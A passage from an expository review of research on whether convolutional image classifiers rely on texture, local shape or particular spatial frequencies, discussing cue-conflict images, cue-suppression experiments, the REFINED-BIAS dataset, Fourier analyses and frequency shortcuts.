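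*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarizes this experiment by saying that the networks classified by texture when the two cues conflicted. The counts don't support such a simple summary, but they do suggest, as does other evidence, that the amount of texture in the picture matters. In their own filled-silhouette experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also found a weaker texture bias in the networks, although they considered those images harder to interpret. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports a more direct test, in which the researchers whitened the backgrounds of the original hybrids and gradually restored them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background.

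Baker and colleagues' results suggest that VGG-19 relies more on local contours than on overall shape. The researchers took six silhouettes that the network had classified correctly and rearranged the parts, leaving most local contours intact. The correct class stayed in the top five for five of the six, and for the sixth, a shirt, the network output "sweatshirt". People who saw the scrambled silhouettes for one second named only 28% of them. When the researchers kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge, the network failed and people had no difficulty.

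Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks use local shape but have no access to global shape. That is a strong conclusion to draw from six images and one network, particularly as the correct class was on average 2.26 times as probable before scrambling as after. Still, the result suggests that even a network with a high shape-bias score may not be using the whole outline, since its "shape" answers to hybrids could come from an ear or the rim of a wheel.

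### Textures in ordinary photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) claim in *Err on the Side of Texture* that texture misleads networks on real photographs as well as on hybrids, which don't occur in practice. They report that over 90% of the images in ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks misclassify, contain a texture other than the one the network has learned for the correct class.

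They began with 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as striped, waffled and scaly. They ran these through ResNet-50 and counted how often it labelled each texture as each object. From the counts they calculated a Texture Association Value for texture i and object j:

TAV_ij = PT_ij × (1 − TH_i) × PO_ij × (1 − OH_j)

PT_ij is the share of pictures of texture i that the network labels as object j, and PO_ij is the share of all "object j" answers that come from texture i. TH_i is an entropy that is low when texture i gets only a few object labels, and OH_j is an entropy that is low when only a few textures get the label j. The value is therefore high when a texture gets almost only one label and almost no other texture gets that label. Many of the strongest pairs make sense, such as waffled textures with waffle irons. The network gave over 25,000 of the pictures, about 7%,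 an object label with more than 96% confidence, which is good evidence that texture alone can be enough for a confident answer.

The next step, deciding which texture a real photograph contains, is less secure. Hoak and colleagues compared the network's output probabilities for the photograph with the association values for each texture and picked the closest match. To check the method, ten graduate students chose among four textures for ordinary ImageNet photographs. They agreed with it 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and 13% for "cobwebbed".

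This method identifies textures from the network's output, not from the photograph. If ResNet-50 wrongly labels a photograph "honeycomb", its output will resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures, so the method will tend to report such a texture even if the photograph contains none. When the network is wrong, the reported texture will therefore rarely match the correct class. ImageNet-A guarantees wrong answers because its creators deleted every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). Hoak and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 0.00% on it.

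Even without this circularity, the 90% figure would mean little, because a method that picked one of the 56 textures evenly at random would disagree with the texture for the correct class about 98% of the time. The more relevant figure is the share of images whose texture matched the network's wrong answer and not the correct class, which was at most 60%. That is far above chance but has the same circularity, as does the finding that networks were up to 66 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet photographs with the usual texture for their class. Some of the mistakes do look like texture errors. For example, ResNet-50 labelled a set of unrelated photographs with similar patterns as honeycomb. How many of the other mistakes are texture errors is unknown. Hoak and colleagues report much the same results for eight networks, including EfficientNet-B0.

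### A cue that loses the conflict may still be useful

The people in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments recognised almost all of the 48 texture pictures when they saw them alone, but texture decided only about 4% of their usable answers to the hybrids. That low share therefore doesn't mean that people can't recognise textures. Similarly, ResNet-50's 22.1% for shape doesn't show that the network can't use shape, or that it ignores shape in an ordinary photograph, where the outline and the surface point to the same class.

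Geirhos and colleagues proposed the texture hypothesis, which holds that textures are "more important than global object shapes" for recognition by these networks. This claim is broader than saying that the networks prefer texture when the two conflict. If it means that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the hybrid images can't settle whether it is true, because every one of them contains both cues.

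## Removing one cue at a time, and the dispute over texture bias

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly by weakening texture, shape or colour in real photographs and recording how much accuracy networks lost. They concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the work, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025, placing it in the top 0.35% of submissions. In 2026, other researchers defended the texture hypothesis or proposed different ways to measure texture bias.

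### Objections to the hybrid images

Burgert and colleagues object that many of the texture images used in the hybrids contain shapes as well as texture. The rows of bottles, for example, contain bottle contours, and a network that answers "bottle" may be responding to those. Kim and colleagues found some support for this. They compared, category by category, networks' accuracy on the hybrids' textures with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Pure textures should show no relation to either, but there was some correlation. Accuracy on the hybrids' shapes correlated much more strongly with accuracy on edge drawings than on silhouettes, so those shapes seem to test recognition of local contours more than of overall outline.

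They also object that the texture fills the background, so it can influence the network's pooled score from more positions than the object can. The objection is fair, given the earlier finding that a fainter background weakens ResNet-50's preference for texture.

The last objection is that the silhouette icons on the response screen may have steered unsure participants towards shape. If so, the human score is too high, but the networks' scores are unaffected because their input did not include the icons.

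### Weakening one cue in ordinary photographs

Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories, and altered them in four ways:

1. To suppress global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the nine tiles, each about 75 pixels wide.
2. To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid, which gives 36 tiles about 37 pixels wide.
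3. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely spares strong edges.
4. To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The bilateral filter replaces the colour at pixel p with a weighted average of the colours I(q) at nearby pixels q. The weights are

w(p, q) = exp(−|p − q|² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−|I(p) − I(q)|² / 2σ_c²)

The first factor gives less weight to distant pixels, as in an ordinary blur. The second gives less weight to pixels of a different colour, so a black dog doesn't blur much into white snow. Burgert and colleagues set σ_c to 170. At that setting, a neighbour at a colour distance of 170 still gets exp(−½), or 61%, of the weight it would get if the colours matched, so the filter softens faint contours along with the texture.

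They also checked that each alteration removed the intended cue. To measure texture, they used the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in rapid pixel-to-pixel changes. To measure shape, they compared edge maps and brightness gradients before and after each alteration. Among five smoothing methods, the bilateral filter had the best balance between removing fine detail and preserving edges. Median and box filters damaged the edges too much, and non-local means left more of the texture.

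Jiang and colleagues point out that these checks can confirm that an alteration changes the intended property, but can't measure how much harder it makes the object to recognise. When they moved a picture five pixels sideways, the shape measures fell sharply, although the object was just as recognisable.

For comparison, people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 category labels or "not clear". The published significance tests use only four scores from people and four from a ResNet-50 per condition, but the differences between the two groups are large.

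### Local shape had the largest effect

The first four columns of figures give relative accuracy.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
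| EfficientNet-B5 | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 | 0.856 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 0.926 | 0.423 | 0.897 | 0.957 | 0.932 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.938 | 0.606 | 0.910 | 0.961 | 0.934 |
| ViT, a transformer | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.929 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.936 |

A network's actual accuracy is its relative accuracy multiplied by the value in the last column. EfficientNet-B5 correctly classified 0.240 × 0.856, or about 21%, of the photographs after the 6×6 shuffle, and 0.892 × 0.856, or 76%, after the texture filter. It was also trained on 300 million additional images, so the smaller EfficientNets trained only on ImageNet may behave differently.

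Every observer lost the most accuracy from the 6×6 shuffle. The basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy under the shuffle and 21% under the texture filter. The modern training recipe reduced both losses without changing the architecture. Burgert and colleagues infer that the texture answers in the original experiment may have reflected reliance on local shape.

The column for global shape supports the older view better. Of the 12 networks Burgert and colleagues tested, all but EfficientNet-B5 lost more from the texture filter than from the 3×3 shuffle, while people lost more from the shuffle. These figures are compatible with the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that texture matters more to networks than *global* shape. They don't prove it, because a 75-pixel tile can contain a whole head or wheel, and the 3×3 shuffle may be the milder alteration.

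Texture matters more when the network classifies images into all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In that test, the average relative accuracy per class was 0.62 without texture and 0.24 after the 6×6 shuffle. Local shape still had the larger effect in 88% of classes. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, guacamole, stone wall and spider's web, most of which have a conspicuous surface pattern.

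Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once, on ImageNet and four smaller photograph collections, to see whether the remaining cue was enough by itself. The results again favoured shape, with the networks doing best with only shape, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

### How firm the measurements are

Burgert and colleagues selected their photographs using a ResNet-50's confidence. This probably explains why the basic ResNet-50 has the highest accuracy of the 12 networks on the original photographs, although most of the others do better on ImageNet as a whole. Its high starting accuracy makes its losses look larger when cues are removed. Comparisons between cues within one network are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the ResNet-50 and the other networks.

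The measured gap between the best networks and people also depends considerably on the scoring rule. A network's answer counted only if the probabilities of all the classes in a category added up to more than 0.5, so a network could lose points when its confidence fell, even if its answer stayed the same. Burgert and colleagues repeated the analysis, accepting the highest-scoring category regardless of its probability. The basic ResNet-50 rose from 0.276 to 0.361 on local shape and from 0.795 to 0.840 on texture, which leaves the order of the cues unchanged. But ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, rose from 0.647 to 0.748 on local shape, nearly matching people's 0.763. The comparison with people is imperfect under either rule, because they could answer "not clear".

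A bigger problem is that shuffling creates straight edges between tiles that don't belong together. To estimate the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide boundaries from the shuffled images onto the unshuffled originals. This produced a visible grid but left every part of the object in place.

| Network | 4×4 grid lines only | 4×4 shuffle | 8×8 grid lines only | 8×8 shuffle |
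|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 0.809 | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.554 | 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.957 | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

Shuffling did more damage than the lines in every case, so Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines alone don't explain the result, but for the two ResNets they explain a good deal of it. There is no lines-only figure for the 6×6 grid used in the main experiment, but the midpoint between the 4×4 and 8×8 figures would be about 0.67 for the basic ResNet-50 and 0.71 for the modern one. On that rough estimate, moving the tiles causes a further loss of 0.40 for the basic ResNet-50, still twice its loss from the texture filter. For the modern ResNet-50, the further loss is only 0.09, which is less than its loss of 0.13 from the texture filter.

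The claim that local shape matters more than texture is fairly well supported for the basic ResNet-50, but much less so for the modern one. The lines also interrupt some real contours, so part of the damage they cause is a loss of shape.

Neither cue disappears completely. The bilateral filter can leave coarse patterns such as broad stripes, and each shuffled tile still contains contours. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that some training recipes blank out parts of images, which may prepare a network for images made of tiles. Some of the modern ResNet-50's advantage on shuffled images could therefore come from training on similarly damaged images rather than from a different use of shape.

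### Why shuffling does so much damage if small patches can suffice

An ordinary ResNet-50 loses most of its accuracy when the tiles of a 6×6 grid are shuffled. This may seem odd, because the tiles are 37 pixels wide and BagNets achieve fairly high accuracy on ImageNet from patches 33 pixels wide.

Part of the explanation is that a BagNet looks at overlapping patches all over the image, not at 36 separate tiles. A 33-pixel patch avoids every cut only if it fits inside a single 37-pixel tile, which happens at about 5 of 37 horizontal positions and 5 of 37 vertical ones, or roughly 2% of all positions. Nearly all the other patches would contain a false edge and a piece of some unrelated part of the picture. Even a BagNet with 33-pixel patches might therefore do badly on such images, although Burgert and colleagues didn't test one.

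Unlike a BagNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 always processes neighbouring parts of an image together during training, so it can come to depend on their arrangement, such as an eye next to an ear. Information that is enough for a BagNet may therefore not be enough for a ResNet-50. The two results also overlap, because many of a BagNet's most useful patches show local shapes.

### Comparing alterations that do equal damage

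Shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing does. One rough correction is to divide the network's relative accuracy by people's. For the basic ResNet-50, this gives 0.86 for global shape, 0.36 for local shape and 0.81 for texture. The gap between the network and people is still by far the largest for local shape, and it is again slightly larger for texture than for global shape.

Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for the damage without using people. They rebuilt the set of 800 photographs following Burgert and colleagues' protocol and suppressed texture with Gaussian blur. Instead of shuffling tiles, they suppressed shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly and so creates no false edges. They applied both at many strengths and measured the damage at each one:

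1. Describe every clean photograph by a long list of numbers, using a fixed formula that records how strongly brightness and colour vary at several scales in 21 regions of the image. No neural network is involved.
2. Find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories, and keep those combinations fixed.
3. Describe the altered photographs in the same way and calculate how well the categories still separate.

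With z_i for the description of image i, μ_k for the average of category k, μ for the overall average and n_k for the number of images in category k, the separation is

J = Σ_k n_k |μ_k − μ|² / Σ_k Σ_(i in k) |z_i − μ_k|²

The top line measures how far apart the categories are, and the bottom line how spread out each one is. The Semantic Degradation Index is then

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

An alteration that halves the separation between categories has an SDI of 0.5. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Three other measures of category separation gave broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two alterations. They argue that Burgert and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because their alterations weren't matched.

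This correction is useful, but the result depends on the index used. The index measures how well a simple statistical method can separate the categories, which may differ from how well a person or a network could. Jiang and colleagues also fitted it with up to 512 dimensions on the same 800 photographs that supply the clean baseline, so J_clean probably reflects some accidental features of those photographs.

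The choice of alterations also matters. In their pilot test, blur removed about 60% of the local brightness variation and 70% of the high-frequency energy, but it also lowered the agreement between the brightness gradients and those of the originals to 0.57, so it weakens fine contours as well as texture. Grid distortion bends contours without breaking them. A network that relies on small local contours, as Burgert and colleagues propose, might therefore also do worse under blur than under distortion.

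### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues still compared shape with texture but replaced both the hybrid images and the scoring. They objected that shape bias hides how strongly a network responds to either cue, which matters in practice because networks rarely recognise either cue in the hybrids. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 classes, an average of 4% of top answers matched the shape, 21% matched the texture and 75% matched neither.

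Converting answers into the 16 categories hides this, because it ignores any top choice outside them. The conversion mainly exaggerates how often the network recognises anything in the image, and has little effect on which cue it appears to prefer. ResNet-50's shape bias is 22% with the 16 categories and 18% or 19% with all labels, depending on which of Kim and colleagues' two analyses one uses.

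People also find the hybrids hard. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues, and the participants identified 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures. Some combinations are badly unbalanced, such as one in which elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard.

The replacement dataset, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. To isolate shape, Kim and colleagues cut out the object, blurred its surface and drew its contours in white on black. To isolate texture, they took patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. In a separate study, 66 people recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

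The new score uses the rank of the correct class among all 1,000:

sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct class)

A first place counts as 1, a second place as 0.5 and a hundredth place as 0.01. Kim and colleagues calculate this score separately for shape and texture images, so a network can score high on both or low on both.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on the hybrids |
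|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50, older recipe | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-50, a modern 600-pass recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 73.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29.4% |

The older ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to both cues, which Kim and colleagues regard as consistent with Burgert and colleagues' findings. The modern recipe makes it much more sensitive to shape, but its shape bias on the hybrids falls slightly. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with tiny changes designed to fool it, raises shape bias to 74% but lowers sensitivity to both cues. This network would look far more human-like on the usual score, but it is worse at using shape by Kim and colleagues' measure. Shape bias on the hybrids also rose, and sensitivity to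 both cues fell, when they stored networks' numbers less precisely, going from 32 bits down to 2.

Kim and colleagues also compared several tests on 32 versions of ResNet-50. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape and adversarial training to have no effect. The results of their own test matched all five expectations. The test using hybrids did not show the expected effect for two of the four shape-oriented kinds, and it showed a large increase for adversarial training. Burgert and colleagues' test found no significant effect for two kinds and a shift towards texture in the networks trained specifically to use shape. These results are evidence against the older tests only if the expectations are right, and some of the groups contained just three networks.

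No image in REFINED-BIAS contains conflicting cues, so it measures how well a network can recognise objects from each cue alone, although Kim and colleagues describe the comparison of the two scores as a preference. It also tests shape and texture on different objects. Equal scores mean that ResNet-50 recognises drawings of hourglasses about as well as patches of strawberry. They don't show that the two cues matter equally in photographs of dogs. When Kim and colleagues used categories without such distinctive cues, none of the four expected increases in shape preference was statistically significant.

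### Whether the architecture is to blame

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) defends the claim that convolutional networks are biased toward texture and traces the bias to their structure. Their filters respond to small neighbourhoods, and pooling discards the exact spatial relations between parts. Kayyam argues that more data and better augmentation can change a network's answers but don't change this mechanism, so the bias may return when conditions change. Kayyam therefore argues that fixing it requires architectures that connect distant parts of the image, for example through feedback connections. *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the conference paper it is based on, adds that apparent evidence for shape bias usually reflects reliance on local fragments.

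Kayyam accompanied the argument with a small experiment, training small networks from scratch on 5,000 images of 28×28 pixels. Every square was filled with stripes and every circle with dots, so either shape or texture was enough to solve the task. When Kayyam swapped the fillings after training, the networks classified the images by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the conflict test and the removal test gave the same result. The texture lay only inside the object, which answers Burgert and colleagues' objection about textured backgrounds, at least for these simple pictures.

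Kayyam, who works at the chip company BrainChip, did not test a pretrained ResNet or EfficientNet in this experiment. A circle and a square a few pixels wide differ mainly at the corners, whereas stripes and dots differ across the whole surface, so texture may have been easier to learn. Texture alone also beat shape alone in a network with no convolutions and in a small transformer, so convolution can't be the whole cause of texture's advantage.

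A version of the convolutional network with fewer active units shifted towards shape, which suggests that architecture has some influence, but the benefit didn't carry over to textured versions of two standard collections of small images. Among the 14 pretrained convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues compared, those with larger receptive fields tended to be more sensitive to shape, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the modern recipe made ResNet-50 more sensitive to shape than any of those 14 without changing its architecture, so architecture doesn't determine the outcome as firmly as Kayyam claims.

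### Common ground

Nobody in this dispute denies that standard convolutional networks usually choose texture over shape in the original hybrid images. Burgert and colleagues question what that choice means. They and Kayyam both describe networks that depend on small local structures more than people do, and both accept that every attempt to remove a cue leaves some of it behind. Much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape is what Kayyam calls local fragments, and Kayyam doesn't count using these fragments as seeing shape.

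Researchers disagree about whether networks rely more on texture or local contour, and about how much training can change this. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, still describe networks as more biased towards texture than people are, but add that many tests have considered only an object's outer contour. Shading, shadows and inner contours also convey shape. The drawings in REFINED-BIAS include some inner contours but no shading, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the drawings may not fully capture three-dimensional form.

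## Frequency patterns that decide the class

The blur that Jiang and colleagues used to suppress texture removes rapid changes in brightness (high frequencies) and leaves slow ones (low frequencies). Other researchers have built experiments on this division, sorting image content by frequency rather than into shape and texture. Convolutional networks can use high-frequency patterns that people can't see, but they get more from low frequencies, contrary to a popular summary of this work that says they rely mainly on the high ones. The small sets of frequencies that are enough to identify a class mostly carry its texture.

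### Splitting an image into waves

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, which look like smooth stripes of light and dark. Each wave has a frequency, a direction and a strength. A row of four pixels with brightness 9, 7, 3 and 1 splits up like this:

| Part of the row | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow wave, one cycle across the row | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
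| Fast wave, two cycles across the row | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

A low-pass filter removes the fast wave and leaves 8, 8, 2, 2, which is a bright half next to a dark half. A high-pass filter keeps only the fast wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, which is a faint alternating pattern that doesn't show the two halves.

For a whole image, researchers count frequency in cycles per image. The fastest horizontal wave in an image 224 pixels wide alternates at every pixel, which makes 112 cycles. The transform produces a grid of numbers called the spectrum, usually arranged with the slowest waves in the centre. With z for the spectrum, a low-pass filter of radius r computes

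z_low(i, j) = z(i, j) if (i, j) lies within r of the centre, and 0 otherwise

and then transforms the result back into an image. The high-pass image comes from the numbers that the low-pass filter set to zero, so the two images add up to the original.

In natural photographs, each doubling of spatial frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. A photograph filtered to keep only its high frequencies therefore looks almost blank, and a mild low-pass filter is hard to notice.

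High frequency and texture are different properties. Fine fur is mostly high-frequency, but a zebra's broad stripes are fairly low-frequency, and a sharp outline requires many frequencies.

### Testing networks on filtered images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how networks could classify new photographs so well when tiny pixel changes could fool them. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, which a network can learn instead of learning about objects. To test this, they made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. In one, they kept only the frequencies within a radius of 11, about 37% of the 32×32 grid. In the other, they removed a random tenth of the frequencies, the same ones in every image. They then trained a 200-layer ResNet on each version and tested each network on every version.

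| Training images | Error on ordinary images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary images made more than four times as many errors when the high frequencies were removed. Depth hardly helped, since a 92-layer version had an error rate of 25.8% on the same images. On photographs of house numbers, the 200-layer network's error rate rose from 1.9% to 8.3%.

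Jo and Bengio concluded that networks tend to learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. Their results support a narrower claim, that a network trained with high frequencies comes to rely on them even though the task hardly requires them. A network that never saw high frequencies in training had an error of only 6.4% on ordinary images. They judged by eye that the filtered objects were still easy to recognise, and didn't test people. Training on all three versions of the images closed most of the gap, but they doubted that this taught the network more than to tolerate those particular filters.

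In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 and gave both to a ResNet-18. They show eight images for which the network classified the high-frequency version correctly, though a person can barely make out anything in it, and misclassified the low-frequency version, which looks almost the same as the original.

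Wang and colleagues chose these eight images to illustrate the effect, so they don't show how common it is. Another experiment in the same paper gave the opposite result. Wang and colleagues trained new networks on only the low-pass or only the high-pass half of the training images, then tested them on ordinary images. At a radius of 12, the first network reached 75.2% accuracy and the second 10.0%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. But the second network was never trained on the low frequencies that dominate an ordinary photograph, so its failure doesn't prove that high frequencies carry no information about the class.

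### How much of the spectrum a network needs

A fairer test uses the same filter in training and testing. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) did this with ImageNet in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. A network still reached more than 30% accuracy under a severe low-pass filter that turned the photographs into blobs of colour, and about 50% under a severe high-pass filter that left the images looking nearly blank. This is good evidence that high frequencies alone can be enough to classify many images. But Yin and colleagues had to stretch the contrast to make the remaining patterns visible in print, so part of the difference between networks and people is that the patterns are faint. People might recognise something in them if they could see them.

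In a supplementary experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images that kept only the lowest 4% or so of all frequencies, a 45×45 block at the centre of the spectrum. It reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for a ResNet-50 trained on the full spectrum. They also found that accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

These networks had adapted to their filters during training. For a network trained on ordinary photographs, the closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who filtered the input of an object detector with a ResNet-50 backbone. Its mean average precision, the standard score for detection, fell from 35.6% to 27.5% without the high frequencies and to 10.7% with only the high frequencies. The detector therefore relied on both, but more on the low frequencies. Some of the loss from removing high frequencies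 is unsurprising, because blurring makes small objects hard for people to see too. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 test images, the detector did better on some objects after the filter removed the fine detail, and Wang and colleagues could see no reason why.

### Noise at one frequency at a time

Instead of removing frequencies, an experimenter can disturb them. Yin and colleagues added a single wave to every image and recorded the error, then repeated this for each frequency and direction:

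altered image = X + r · v · U_ij

Here X is the image, U_ij is the wave at position (i, j) of the spectrum, v is its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. Plotting the network's error for every position gives a Fourier heat map. The ImageNet experiments use a strength that shifts a typical pixel by about 7% of the brightness range.

The standard ResNet-50 withstood only waves of the very lowest frequencies. Some higher-frequency waves brought its accuracy below 30%, and waves 50% stronger could push it below 10% while people could still recognise the object. The published ImageNet map stops at 31 cycles per image, out of a possible 112, so it shows sensitivity to fairly low and middle frequencies, although people often cite such maps as evidence of a high-frequency weakness. The CIFAR-10 map covers the whole spectrum and shows that the standard network was vulnerable at nearly every frequency.

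The frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on how it was trained. Adding random noise to its training images made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to high-frequency patterns and more sensitive to the lowest-frequency ones. Its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on images with artificial fog, which mainly alters low frequencies.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave a similar test to people as well as networks. Their method, critical band masking, comes from research on hearing and relies on the idea that noise interferes most in the frequency band an observer is using.

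1. Convert photographs from 16 everyday categories to greyscale and reduce their contrast to 20%, so that added noise won't push pixels past black or white.
2. Add noise confined to one octave, which is a range from one frequency to double that frequency. There were seven such bands and four strengths of noise.
3. For each band, find the strength at which accuracy drops to 50%.
4. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. Its width measures how broad a range of frequencies the observer is sensitive to.

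The test included fourteen people and 76 pretrained networks. The people had unlimited time, and the human curve was about one octave wide, the same width earlier studies found for reading letters. It typically peaked between 28 and 56 cycles per image, where a light stripe and a dark stripe together cover four to eight pixels. The networks' curves were two to four times as wide and extended beyond the human range in both directions. Noise too coarse or too fine to bother a person can therefore still cause a network to fail.

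This fits the result for the low-pass ResNet-50. The filter let through waves of up to 22 cycles per image horizontally and vertically, mostly lower in frequency than the ones people are most sensitive to, and the network still reached 70.8%. Networks seem able to use both coarse patterns that people don't need and fine ones that people don't notice.

The centre, width and height of the curve accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias among the networks. This is only a correlation, and it is hard to explain simply. Adversarial training raises shape bias towards the human level, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it also makes the band even wider, and so less like the human one.

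Noise experiments are limited because noise can mislead a network even at frequencies the network doesn't need. Equal noise is also a far larger disturbance, relative to the photograph, at high frequencies than at low ones. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) instead took the Fourier transform of the gradient, which measures how the network's loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. They found that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, but that these depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A general statement about which frequencies "CNNs" use is therefore unlikely to hold for every set of weights.

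### Which frequencies networks learn first

Many papers state that neural networks learn low frequencies first, which seems to contradict the popular claim that they rely on high frequencies. Some of the confusion arises because "frequency" has two meanings. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes the frequency of an image from the frequency of a response, which measures how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. A network can respond in a smooth and simple way to a very fine texture, so a rule about smooth responses doesn't establish which image frequencies the network uses.

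There is mixed evidence about which image frequencies networks rely on. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and during its first pass through the data it could already correctly classify about 40% of training images with most of their high frequencies removed. They suggested that low frequencies are a better guide than high frequencies to the labels people assigned.

Shunxin Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, using artificial images so they could choose which frequencies carried the information. (Haohan Wang was the first author of the 2019 paper.) They built four datasets of four classes each. In each dataset, one class had waves from only one quarter of the spectrum, ranging from the lowest quarter in the first dataset to the highest in the fourth. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four datasets,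 even when it contained only the highest frequencies. Image classification networks apparently start with whatever separates the classes most easily, which in photographs is often, but not always, something coarse.

### Frequency shortcuts

If a few frequencies are enough to separate one class from the rest, a network may learn little else about that class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues call such a set a frequency shortcut. To find shortcuts in networks trained on ten ImageNet classes, they deleted one frequency at a time from the images of each class and measured how much the network's loss rose. They then removed all but the 5% of frequencies whose deletion had raised the loss most.

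Larger networks had different shortcuts from smaller ones, but not necessarily fewer. With 5% of the spectrum left, ResNet-18 still recognised 80% of the zebras, 80% of the Siamese cats and 54% of the container ships, but none of the wagons. ResNet-50 recognised only 16% of the zebras, but 70% of the container ships and 54% of the airliners.

Wang and colleagues also counted false alarms. When they applied the container-ship filter to images from the other nine classes, ResNet-50 labelled 23% of them as container ships. They took this as evidence that the frequencies are specific to the class. But it could also mean that the network tends to label any strange, sparse image a container ship, which would make a high detection rate less impressive. The clearest example of this problem is a ResNet-18 that they trained on images with replaced textures. It recognised 98% of the filtered Siamese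 cats, but gave the same label to 55% of the filtered images from other classes.

They concluded that shortcuts can be textures, shapes or colours, depending on what makes a class easy to separate. The zebra shortcut was a texture. ResNet-18 labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence, and labelled a horse as an ox. They also tested their networks on drawings, sculptures and toys of related animals and vehicles, with horses in place of zebras, and ResNet-50 labelled 6% of the horses as zebras. They count this as a failure to learn the animal's shape. That standard is debatable because the network had no class for horses and "ox" is not an absurd answer.

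### Searching the spectrum for 1,000 classes

Deleting frequencies one by one is slow, and it misses frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, replaced it with a hierarchical search that could handle all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It proceeds from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the spectrum into large patches, 56×56 frequencies each, and draw 500 random sets, each containing 60% of the patches.
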